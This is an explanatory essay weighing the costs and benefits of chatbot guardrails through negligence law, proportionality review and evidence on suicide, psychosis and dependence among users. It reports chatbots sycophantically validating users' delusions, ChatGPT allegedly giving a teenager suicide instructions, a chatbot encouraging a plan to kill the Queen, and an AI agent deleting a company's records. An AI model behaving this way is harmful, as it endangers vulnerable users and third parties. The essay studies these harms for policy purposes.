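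The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, figures updated March 2026) values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Using $14.2 million in the example lowers every break-even share by about 30%, to roughly 0.25% for the crisis feature, 7% for the age check and 14% for the ban. The crisis feature remains far easier to justify than the other two.

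Age is a harder question, and it matters here because many proposed guardrails protect children. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued a minor's death at $26 million in some calculations, twice the adult value. The commission withdrew the guidance in a notice in the Federal Register (2026). It cited thin evidence from a handful of surveys, the abrupt halving of the value at age 18, and the impression that officials were inflating benefits to get the rules they wanted.

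Another approach is to value each year of life. Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026) carries the abstract of an article in which the economist W. Kip Viscusi estimates this value at $600,000 to $800,000, using a 3% interest rate. If each year were worth the same at every age, a teenager's death that took away 60 years of life would count for about $17 million to $22 million, and an older person's death that took away ten years would count for $5 million to $7 million. With V at $20 million, the age check would break even at an attributable share of 5% instead of 10%. This difference matters, but an estimate of the attributable share could easily be wrong by more than a factor of two.

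### The same comparison in negligence law

American judges have made a similar comparison since the 1940s. In January 1944, a group of barges broke away from a pier in New York Harbor. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, the worker responsible for the barge, had gone ashore the previous afternoon.

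In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided whether a barge's owner was partly to blame for losses after the barge broke away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that a barge will break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under this test, an owner who fails to take a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L.

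B corresponds to C in the guardrail inequality, and P × L corresponds to the harm. Hand's formula has no separate terms for the attributable share or the fraction prevented, but the court considered both when it divided the damages. The owner recovered all of the collision damage because the bargee could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, but only part of the loss from the sinking because the bargee could have called for help before the barge sank.

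Hand also counted the loss of liberty as a burden. He wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and the court required someone on board only during daylight working hours. It did not decide what owners had to do at night. Similarly, a crisis detector burdens users less if it intervenes only when there are strong signs of danger than if it reacts to every sad message.

*Operational Agency* (2026) applies Hand's test to AI, with B as the cost of content filters, guardrails and human oversight. It connects the test to a product liability rule that a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks. A chatbot without a crisis feature could be defective under this rule if the feature was cheap and effective. *Operational Agency* also suggests that an AI system's own risk assessments could supply P and L, the probability and severity of harm.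 These assessments might show what a developer could have known, but they are predictions and can't replace a measured rate of harm.

A developer can't justify omitting a guardrail just because competitors omit it too. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner breached its duty of care by not having a working radio receiver on board, even though tugboats commonly went without one.

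Developers could also argue that the benefits of AI agents far outweigh even large risks. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) anticipates this defence and warns against trusting developers to predict the benefits accurately if they also say they can't predict the harms. More fundamentally, the defence compares the risks with the value of the whole product, when C is only the cost of the guardrail. A chatbot's usefulness is a strong argument against banning it, but not against adding a crisis feature that leaves nearly all of that usefulness intact.

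Negligence law is limited in practice because victims usually sue after the harm has happened and can collect only from a company that is able to pay. Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company facing claims that its products contributed to several teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. It calls on Congress to make companies take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, run safety evaluations, and publish the results. The evaluations could be at least as valuable as the duty to take precautions, because without them courts and regulators lack good numbers for comparing a guardrail's cost with the harm it prevents.

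### Proportionality review

European courts use a more structured test when a government limits a fundamental right. The UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a case about sanctions on Russia, restates it in four stages. The measure must have an aim important enough to justify limiting the right, and it must be suitable, meaning rationally connected to that aim. It must also be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would do, and it must strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests. A company that adds a crisis feature voluntarily would not normally face this test, but a law requiring the feature could.

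The crisis feature, the age check and the ban all aim to prevent suicides, and that aim is clearly important enough. Whether they are suitable depends largely on e. An age check can protect only the people it keeps out, so it cannot prevent a fifth of the attributable deaths unless at least a fifth of them are among minors. If nearly all the victims were adults, the check would do little to prevent suicides. The assumption that a ban prevents every attributable death is also generous, since some users would switch to another chatbot or run an open-weight model at home.

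The age check is hard to justify as necessary. In the example, it prevents no more deaths than the crisis feature but costs almost 29 times as much. If both protect the same people, the age check is unnecessary even when the attributable share is far above 10%. A government could more easily defend it as an addition that protects children the feature misses. If it prevented a fifth of the attributable deaths that remained with the feature in place, it would break even at an attributable share of 12.5%.

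The ban may still be necessary. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) quotes Lord Reed's fuller wording of the test, under which a milder alternative counts only if it works "without unacceptably compromising" the objective. The crisis feature prevents only a fifth of the attributable deaths, so a government could argue that it fails this condition. Opponents would answer that the government should at least try the milder measures together first.

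The ban is most vulnerable when judges weigh the harm it prevents against the burden it imposes. Even if the chatbot caused 2,000 deaths a year, the ban would take it away from 100 million people, nearly all of whom would never have died because of it. The age check would deprive minors of the service and make every adult prove their age. The crisis feature would mostly cause unwanted interruptions.

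The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022) is a useful precedent because it concerns automatic filters. Poland had challenged an EU copyright rule that in practice makes some large platforms scan what users upload. The judges upheld the rule, partly because it protected parody and gave users a remedy for wrongful blocking. They found the rule necessary even though Poland had proposed an alternative with fewer obligations, as Wolters Kluwer's *Article 17 survives, but freedom of expression safeguards are key* explains. But they held that a filter that could not adequately tell lawful from unlawful content would not strike a fair balance.

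By that standard, a law requiring chatbots to end every conversation that mentions suicide would be hard to defend, because it would cut off novelists, students and bereaved people. A law requiring them to give a helpline number would be much easier to defend, since the conversation could continue.

Proportionality review and the cost-benefit inequality can lead to different results. Under the inequality, small gains for millions of people can outweigh a severe loss for a few. Judges reviewing proportionality consider how severely a measure affects the people whose rights it limits, and they don't have to convert everything into money. This protects minorities better but makes decisions harder to predict.

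### Objections to the calculation

Many people find it offensive to put a price on a life, but Sunstein replies that agencies price small risks, not lives. At the crisis feature's break-even point, the question is whether an average user would pay 70 cents a year to reduce the risk of death by 7 in 100 million. He also argues that governments spend a definite amount on safety whether or not they admit the trade-off, and that stating the amount makes them more consistent and accountable.

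Refusing to put a price on health can also mean it gets less weight, because when costs appear in dollars and lives do not, officials can easily treat the lives as worth nothing. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency is ending its longstanding practice of calculating the economic benefits of better health when it sets pollution limits. Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, criticises US agencies more generally for overlooking key benefits of the rules they are repealing.

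These replies answer only part of the objection. Estimates of the value of a statistical life often rely on the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. Sunstein admits that workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are and that many other things affect where they work. V is therefore a convention supported by some evidence, so a guardrail that passes only at one value of V is weakly justified.

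In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubts that break-even analysis improves decisions in hard cases. Officials who can't estimate a risk may be no better at judging its upper and lower limits, and they tend to find support for what they already believe. They may also ask only whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point, and so ignore a small chance of much greater harm.

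That would be a mistake. Suppose officials think there is a 90% chance that a chatbot causes 0.1% of its users' suicides and a 10% chance that it causes 5%. The share is then very likely below the crisis feature's break-even point of 0.35%. But the probability-weighted average is 0.59%, so the feature's expected benefits outweigh its expected drawbacks. This method doesn't work when nobody can supply even rough probabilities.

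Another objection is that the inequality adds up gains and losses regardless of who has them. Most users and the company may benefit from a chatbot while a few vulnerable people bear nearly all the harm. Sunstein discusses a similar problem in valuing public bathrooms that wheelchair users can use without help. Even if each wheelchair user would pay only $200 a year for this access, it might be worth more than that because it could greatly improve their lives and promote equal opportunity.

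One answer is to reuse the break-even method. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) gives the example of a project whose benefits exceed its costs by $5 million but which would kill a thousand sea otters. The project is worthwhile only if each otter is worth less than $5,000. The article then considers a rule whose costs exceed its measurable benefits but which helps poor people.

The same calculation applies to the age check. If the chatbot caused 7.5% of the deaths, the check would save 150 lives, valued at $1.5 billion, at a cost of $2 billion. Someone who wants to prioritize children would have to decide whether protecting them is worth the extra $500 million, or $3.3 million per life. Many people would say it is. The total of $13.3 million per life would still be lower than the Department of Transportation's official value.

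Some rights should not be weighed this way. An official who applied the inequality mechanically to sexual images of children might count the disappointment of people who want them as part of C, and permit the images if enough people wanted them. To avoid this, a government has to decide what may count before it calculates, and it should give no weight to a benefit that consists of violating a child's rights, however many people want it. Legislators sometimes waive the requirement for cost-benefit analysis altogether. The notice in the Federal Register mentions several child-safety laws in which Congress did so, including Reese's Law, which covers button batteries.

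Even when a use of AI is prohibited, someone must decide how far to go in enforcing the ban. The developer of an image generator must choose how strict to make its filter, and a stricter one will block more innocent family photographs and medical images. Putting a dollar value on each case of harm may add little to that decision. Farber cites a US analysis of rules against prison rape that valued a forcible rape of an adult prisoner at $310,000 or $480,000. He calculates that this implies someone would accept an additional 1 in 100 chance of rape each year for about $4,000 more in pay, and he sees no particular reason to trust that. For harms like these, officials can compare the number of cases a stricter filter would prevent with the number of lawful images it would block, and defend their choice without converting either number into dollars.

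A different objection is that adults may consent to many risks to their own lives, and some would resent a guardrail meant to protect them from a chatbot they chose to use. This is a strong objection to the ban. At its break-even point, the ban would deprive the average user of something worth $200 a year to remove a 1 in 50,000 risk of death, and any adult who thought the chatbot was not worth that risk could stop using it.

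People can't give informed consent to a risk that the company has not measured or disclosed. Children and people in a suicidal crisis may be unable to judge the risk even with good information, and the victim of a sexual deepfake may never have used the system that made it. Consent is therefore a much stronger argument against restricting informed adults than against guardrails that protect children or third parties. A company could let adults switch off a guardrail designed for suicidal crises, which would reduce the burden on users who don't want it, but some of the people who most need it would probably switch it off too.

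## Harm to people who talk with chatbots

The example in the previous section used invented numbers for how often chatbot users come to harm (h) and what share of that harm the chatbot causes (a). There is now real evidence on suicide, psychosis, loneliness and dependence among users, and few other near-term harms have been studied as much. But most of it bears on only one of the two quantities. A lawsuit can contain a detailed account of how a chatbot may have contributed to one death, but it doesn't show how common such deaths are. A company can count its suicidal users without knowing whether the chatbot made any of them worse.

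### How a conversation could cause harm

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Reinforcement learning from human feedback encourages it, because people often prefer answers that tell them they are right. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez et al., 2026) cites research in *Science* in which popular models validated users 50% more than humans did, including in potentially harmful situations.

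They propose a mechanism by which sycophancy could contribute to psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions (false beliefs held despite strong evidence against them). The process often begins with ordinary use, such as homework or office work. The chatbot is helpful, so the user comes to trust it and raises more personal or philosophical subjects. Someone who is lonely or under stress is more likely to keep going. When the user mentions an unusual belief, the chatbot agrees and may invent facts that support it. The user then states the belief with more confidence, and the chatbot agrees again. Meanwhile, the user may be sleeping less and seeing fewer of the people who would disagree. Despair could grow in a similar way if a chatbot kept agreeing with a suicidal user that their situation was hopeless.

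Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that this risk usually builds over days or weeks, so safety tests that grade a single reply will miss much of it. They cite an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which models performed worse over several turns than in one. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, and it describes work to fix this in *Helping people when they need it most*.

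*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a study, led by Jared Moore of Stanford University, of chat logs from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, more than 20,000 per person, and over 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. So the proposed mechanism was present in these conversations. But the study had no comparison group of contented users. If chatbots flatter everyone this much, sycophancy alone can't explain why these 19 people reported harm.

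Other researchers test chatbots with invented patients. In a study summarised in JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, all three versions of ChatGPT tested often gave replies that were inappropriate or only partly appropriate. Such tests show that a chatbot can say something harmful to a person with psychosis, but they don't measure what happens to the person afterwards.

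Psychosis can also lead to heavy chatbot use. Someone in its early stages may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot all night. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider this explanation equally plausible, and think the heavy use could then make the illness worse. A transcript from such a night would look much the same whether the chatbot had started the illness, aggravated it or had no effect on it.

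### Lawsuits and press reports

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. According to Morrin and colleagues, the conversations included more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot allegedly gave him instructions and offered to help with a suicide note. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had been having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

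Both sides could be right about the facts. A long history of suicidal thoughts makes it more likely that Raine would have been in danger without ChatGPT. But most people with such thoughts do not die by suicide, so the history doesn't show that he would have died anyway. The chat log is the most detailed evidence available, but it can't show what would have happened if Raine had used no chatbot, or one that responded better.

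*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California court's order on coordinating the litigation, lists the Raine case. By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of the newest, a Lebanese father alleges that ChatGPT steered his 15-year-old son towards dark philosophical ideas and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when the boy became suicidal. The two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

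Other cases are proceeding separately or have ended without a finding. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several suits, including one over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III. The court filings contain no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026).

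States have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the main charge is deception, because OpenAI allegedly told parents and other users that its products were safe when they were not. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to do so (AP, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). A state could win a deception claim even if no one has established what share of suicides chatbots cause.

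Even if every family won, the verdicts would be weak evidence about h, because a lawsuit requires relatives who find the chat log, suspect the chatbot and find a lawyer, and many families will never look. The verdicts would be better evidence about a, but only for individual deaths. A jury in a civil case typically decides whether the chatbot more likely than not contributed to the death. Thirty verdicts for the families would establish that the attributable share is above zero, but not whether it is 0.1% or 10%.

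Press reports have a similar problem. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News for stories linking a chatbot to a specific psychiatric crisis and found 71 articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with enough detail, 35 reported a suicide death and 12 a psychiatric hospitalisation. Among articles involving minors, 19 of 21 reported a death, compared with 17 of 35 for adults.

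These figures count articles, so a death that several newspapers covered counts several times. Editors are also more likely to report a teenager's suicide than an adult's sleepless month, and the researchers' search terms included "ChatGPT suicide". The figures therefore don't show that more than half of the people harmed by chatbots die. Nobody knows how many similar crises went unreported, or how many users had long conversations without harm. The reports are also weak evidence that chatbots caused the harm. About half of the articles relied on chat logs or screenshots, and only one cited police or medical documents.

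Chung and colleagues' method could not correct another bias. When a chatbot helps to prevent a suicide, there is no death or lawsuit to report, so the press usually doesn't cover it. Counting press reports can therefore reveal a danger worth investigating, but not whether chatbots do more harm than good.

### Hospital records

Doctors' notes are less selective than newspapers because clinicians record ordinary cases along with dramatic ones. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis or mania who became delusional while using a chatbot. She came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother, and the chatbot reassured her that she wasn't crazy. She had also been sleeping very little and taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite a Danish review of psychiatric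 notes that identified 38 patients with harmful effects of chatbot use, most often delusions, suicidality and self-harm.

The largest set of records comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Clinicians there had noticed more patients with delusions related to AI, so Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. They published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), a summary in Psychiatric News, reports that 28 of the patients, or 0.013%, had psychosis linked to using a chatbot.

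In the preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, researchers searched medical records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", removed those in which the main diagnosis did not include psychosis, and had three people read the notes of the rest. Of the 73 patients left, 28 had chatbot-linked psychosis, 28 had delusions about AI but no documented use of it, and 17 had used chatbots with neutral results. The second group is a reason not to treat every delusion about AI as harm from a chatbot. People with psychosis have long had delusions about radio and television, so some will have delusions about AI without ever opening a chatbot.

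The raters also classified the chatbot's role into four categories. Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) sets out a typology with the same four roles in an interview with John Torous, a Harvard Medical School psychiatrist who helped develop it. Each role has different implications for the attributable share.

| Role of the chatbot | What happens | What might not have happened without it |
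|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | It triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it | The illness itself |
| Amplifier | It makes existing symptoms worse | The worsening, such as a relapse or hospital stay |
| Co-author | It helps to build a story that leads to risky action | The action |
| Object | The delusion is about the chatbot | Probably nothing, since the person would likely have fallen ill anyway |

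Torous cites a chatbot that encouraged a British teenager's plan to kill the Queen as an example of a co-author. The teenager broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to carry out the plan.

In the Vanderbilt records, the chatbot was an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases (64%) and the object in six (21%), which leaves at most four in which it could have been the catalyst. This fits Torous's own experience. When he read about "AI psychosis" in the news, he expected a wave of patients, but it never came, and he thinks chatbots very rarely cause psychosis in people who weren't already developing it. A chatbot that only amplifies an illness can still do serious damage. For example, a person who is managing an illness well may relapse after weeks of sleepless conversation with a chatbot.

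The denominator of the 0.013% figure includes patients who never used a chatbot and leaves out chatbot users who have never been to Vanderbilt for mental health care. If a third of the patients had used chatbots, the rate among users would be three times as high, about 0.04%. The count is also incomplete, because a keyword search finds a case only if the clinician asked about chatbots and wrote down the answer. On the other hand, some of the 28 people would have become just as ill without a chatbot. The study covered a single medical centre and used a rating system that nobody has clinically validated.

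Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o, an unusually sycophantic model, in May 2024. Sycophancy could explain the increase, but so could the large growth in the number of people using chatbots. The study covers about 17 months before the release and 23 months after it. If average use was about four and a half times as high in the later period as in the earlier one, growth alone would produce this split, and growth on that scale is plausible for those years. Clinicians may also have started asking about chatbots once "AI psychosis" was in the news, which would have raised the later count further.

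People in a first episode of psychosis may be more vulnerable. Of the patients with chatbot-linked psychosis, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no documented use. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, thinks people in the early stages turn to chatbots because they are "hungry for answers" about confusing new experiences. Age may also explain the difference, since first episodes tend to occur in young people, who may use chatbots more.

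### How many users are in distress

OpenAI can see conversations that hospitals have no record of, and in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) it estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. If the rate for suicidal planning or intent still held among the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in September 2026, about 1.8 million people would have such conversations each week.

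OpenAI acknowledges that something this rare is hard to measure. If 1,500 of every million users were planning suicide, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. More than 40% of its flags would be false. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

In the inequality, h is the share of users who suffer a bad outcome in a year, such as a suicide or a hospital admission. OpenAI counts people who talk about suicide in a week, so even a perfect count would not give h. Most of these people will not attempt suicide. OpenAI may also count the same person in many weeks, and it misses people who hide their intentions from ChatGPT.

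The figure also doesn't measure ChatGPT's effect on these users, since many of those 1.8 million people will have been in distress before they opened it. To find that effect, researchers would have to compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots, or follow them to see whether they got better or worse. The estimate does show how many people a crisis-response feature could reach, and so how many a badly designed one could fail.

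### Research on loneliness and dependence

Loneliness and dependence are common enough to study with surveys and experiments. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, collected 119 articles on harm and graded the kind of evidence in each. ("LLM" stands for large language model.)

| Topic | Articles | Main kinds of evidence | What it supports |
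|---|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Arguments and editorials | Possible harms, with no rates |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | Mostly tests with invented patients | Chatbots can respond badly; the effect on users is unknown |
| Relying on chatbots for thinking | 15 | Correlations, interviews and three experiments | Worse performance on some later tasks |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | Mostly one-off surveys that look for correlations | Dependence goes with loneliness, anxiety and depression |
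| Psychosis | 7 | Six conceptual articles and one test of chatbots | Plausible mechanisms |

Worse thinking is therefore the best-supported harm, ahead of suicide and psychosis. In experiments, people who had handed a task such as writing an essay to a chatbot did worse at later tasks, although the results for critical thinking are mixed and nobody has studied the long-term effects. The evidence for this harm is stronger partly because researchers can ethically assign students to write with or without a chatbot but can't ethically put people in a suicidal crisis. The weak evidence about suicide doesn't suggest that the harm is small.

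Diel and colleagues describe one randomised controlled trial on dependence on chatbots, with 981 participants. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on problematic use, but voluntary use predicted worse psychosocial outcomes and more dependence.

The trial's link between voluntary chatbot use and loneliness or dependence is only a correlation, because participants weren't randomly assigned to voluntary use. Those who chose to talk to a chatbot may have been lonelier to begin with. The assigned conditions showed no effect, which is better evidence that ordinary use does little harm to the average person over the course of a study. But the trial is too small to show much about rare disasters. At a rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, 981 people followed for a full year would have an average of 0.1 suicides.

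A study that assessed 3,843 adolescents twice found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The adolescents seemed to be using chatbots to escape problems they already had. This suggests that chatbots cause little of the anxiety and depression among their users, at least over the interval between the two assessments.

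Not all the evidence supports that conclusion. Diel and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found associations in both directions, with lonely people using chatbots more and chatbot users becoming lonelier. In another study, 76% of 1,000 users had light to moderate dependence. That figure is hard to interpret because many researchers in this field adapt their questionnaires from ones about smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody has checked the results against clinical diagnoses. Some of the questionnaires also fail to distinguish a person who can't stop confiding in a chatbot from one who relies on it for work.

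Diel and colleagues included preprints, did not assess the quality of individual studies and deliberately left out research on benefits. They also write in their limitations section that they found no randomised controlled trials, which is hard to reconcile with the trial they describe. They warn readers against concluding from their review that chatbots are mostly harmful.

### Benefits to users in distress

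In surveys that Diel and colleagues cite, between 24% and 48.7% of users had turned to a language model for mental health support. Chatbots are available at any hour, seem nonjudgmental, and cost little or nothing in places where therapists are expensive or have long waiting lists. Both patients and clinicians see potential in this use.

The first systematic reviews and meta-analyses suggest that chatbots can work as clinical tools, but the studies they cover typically tested chatbots built for mental health, often with clinicians supervising. Most reports of severe harm concern general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that people use alone. Evidence about one kind of chatbot therefore doesn't show whether the other helps or harms people.

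Evidence on everyday use is thinner, but not all of it is negative. Chatbots typically give adequate safety information when someone asks about suicide, though they make mistakes in more complicated cases. One survey found that regular users seldom encountered harmful content. Some people also value a bond with a companion chatbot and benefit from it. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, who described the loss as similar to the death of a loved one. Taking a chatbot away can therefore hurt its users, though their grief could be evidence of unhealthy dependence or of how much comfort the app had given.

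Ending a conversation can also do harm. Morrin and colleagues note that people who call crisis lines often improve while they are talking, and that an unexpected disconnection can interrupt that improvement. They compare a chatbot that abruptly refuses to discuss suicide to a therapist who walks out when the conversation gets difficult. A guardrail designed to stop harmful conversations could also stop helpful ones, though no study has shown that abrupt refusals leave chatbot users worse off.

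The evidence of benefit has the same gaps as the evidence of harm. Satisfied users may credit a chatbot with a recovery that would have happened anyway, and no one has counted the suicides that chatbots have prevented. If ChatGPT talked one in 10,000 of those 1.8 million people out of suicide and drove another one in 10,000 to it, it would save 180 lives and cause 180 deaths, and neither effect could be detected from these sources. In the cost-benefit inequality, the deaths would raise the attributable share, while the lives saved would count against a ban but hardly against a helpline message.

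### The plausible range for the attributable share

The known cases are too few to make up a large share of suicides. At the illustrative rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, there would be 120,000 suicides a year among 1.2 billion users. If all 36 cases in the press review had been suicides caused by chatbots in a single year, they would account for 0.03% of that total.

The true share could be much higher because most cases would never reach the press. If chatbots caused 1% of the 120,000 suicides, that would be 1,200 deaths a year, and reporters would have missed about 97% of them. That is easy to believe, since many families never see the chat log. A share of 20% would mean 24,000 deaths a year. That many deaths would probably leave more trace in clinics, courts and newspapers, but no source rules out a share that high.

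The hospital records allow a similar estimate for psychosis, but it requires an assumption about how many patients were at risk. Suppose 5,000 of the Vanderbilt patients had psychosis and had used a chatbot. The four possible catalyst cases would be 0.08% of them. Adding the 18 amplifier cases would raise the share to 0.44%. If clinicians' notes missed nine out of ten cases, these shares would be 0.8% and 4.4%.

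A reasonable range for both outcomes is therefore from near zero to about 5%. The upper end is a judgement, because nobody has measured it. For loneliness, anxiety and depression, the evidence doesn't support even a rough number. It supports only the conclusion that much of the association with chatbot use comes from distressed people seeking out chatbots.

This range is wide, but narrow enough to separate some guardrails from others. In the invented example, the crisis-response feature broke even at an attributable share of 0.35%, which lies inside the range, while the age check needed 10% and the ban 20%. The share may also vary widely between groups. If it is 1% among all users, it could be far higher among people in a first episode of psychosis, which would strengthen the case for measures aimed at them.

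Simply following users and counting suicides would not narrow the range much. Among 100 million people, about 10,000 would die by suicide each year, and chance alone would typically move that total up or down by about 100. A chatbot that caused 1% of the deaths would add about 100, which is no more than the typical variation from chance.

Morrin and colleagues propose a better approach, in which clinicians would report suspected cases and patients would donate their chat transcripts and let researchers link them to health records, including hospital admissions and self-harm. To estimate what share of the harm is attributable to chatbots, researchers would also need transcripts from similar patients who used chatbots and stayed well, and the records of others who didn't use them. Comparing the transcripts would show whether long, sycophantic conversations are more common among the people who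 came to harm.

Morrin and colleagues also suggest supervised experiments that vary how sycophantic a chatbot is and how it ends a difficult conversation. Researchers could measure how convinced participants become of a belief, whether they still consider evidence against it, how strongly they want to keep talking and how well they sleep that night. A company could extend this approach by releasing a less sycophantic model to a random half of its users first, then comparing the health of the two halves using records from users who had agreed to share them. Hospital admissions for self-harm would be a better measure than deaths because they are much more common.

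## Harm to others from misuse, automated decisions and AI agents

Unlike people who talk to a chatbot, some people harmed by an AI system did not choose to use it, and many of them never will. They include a woman whose colleague makes a fake nude picture of her, a family who lost their benefits after a computer scored their application as risky, and a company whose records an AI agent deleted.

A user's consent does not excuse these harms, because users can accept risks only for themselves. Someone who accepts an image generator's terms cannot consent for the people in the photographs they upload, and those people cannot protect themselves by switching to a safer product. A company that adds a filter may lose customers to a less strict competitor, and the people the filter protects do not pay the company, so it has little financial reason to add one.

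A risk can be acceptable even if the people exposed to it never consented. Pedestrians never agreed to live among cars, yet governments allow driving because its benefits are large and widely shared, and they require brakes, licences and insurance. By similar reasoning, AI systems that put strangers at some risk would be acceptable if developers took the precautions that the risk justifies. How much risk AI adds depends on what criminals and officials would have done without it.

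### Marginal risk

People faked nude photographs, impersonated relatives on the phone and broke into computers long before generative AI. Marginal risk is the harm AI adds to such crimes. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating this risk. The steps are meant for comparing open-weight models with closed models and older technologies, but they work for misuse of AI in general.

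An analyst starts by describing the threat precisely. For voice cloning, it might be a criminal who phones a grandparent in the voice of a grandchild and asks for bail money. The analyst then estimates how often this crime succeeds without AI and checks which defences already exist, such as bank delays on unusual transfers. After that, the analyst looks for evidence that AI makes the crime more common or more successful despite those defences. Finally, the analyst asks how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, perhaps by agreeing on a family password, and states the assumptions behind the estimate.

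Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They assessed two cases themselves, and judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made without consent and low for finding software flaws automatically. The second judgement is now out of date because the models they assessed were much less capable than those of 2026.

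A small marginal risk can still lead to large harm. If AI added 2% to annual fraud losses of $10 billion, victims would lose another $200 million a year.

### Sexual images of real people and children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal in the first half of 2026. That was 40% more than the roughly 4,500 it found in all of 2025, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). Most of the children depicted were girls.

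A larger figure for 2025, 8,029, includes videos. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts this 14% higher than the previous year's total, but offenders had also shifted towards making videos. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,440. Subtracting the videos from each year's total suggests that still images fell by about a third in 2025 before rising sharply in 2026. Annual percentages for one kind of material are therefore a poor guide to the trend.

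The AI videos were also more severe. Category A, the category for the worst material under UK law, accounted for 65% of AI videos and 43% of other videos (Jacques, 2026, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*).

The IWF counts images that its analysts have seen and judged illegal, so it misses those that offenders keep on their own computers or exchange in private groups. The counts also do not show how many children were harmed, since IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some children appear repeatedly and that creators sometimes make large sets of images of the same child.

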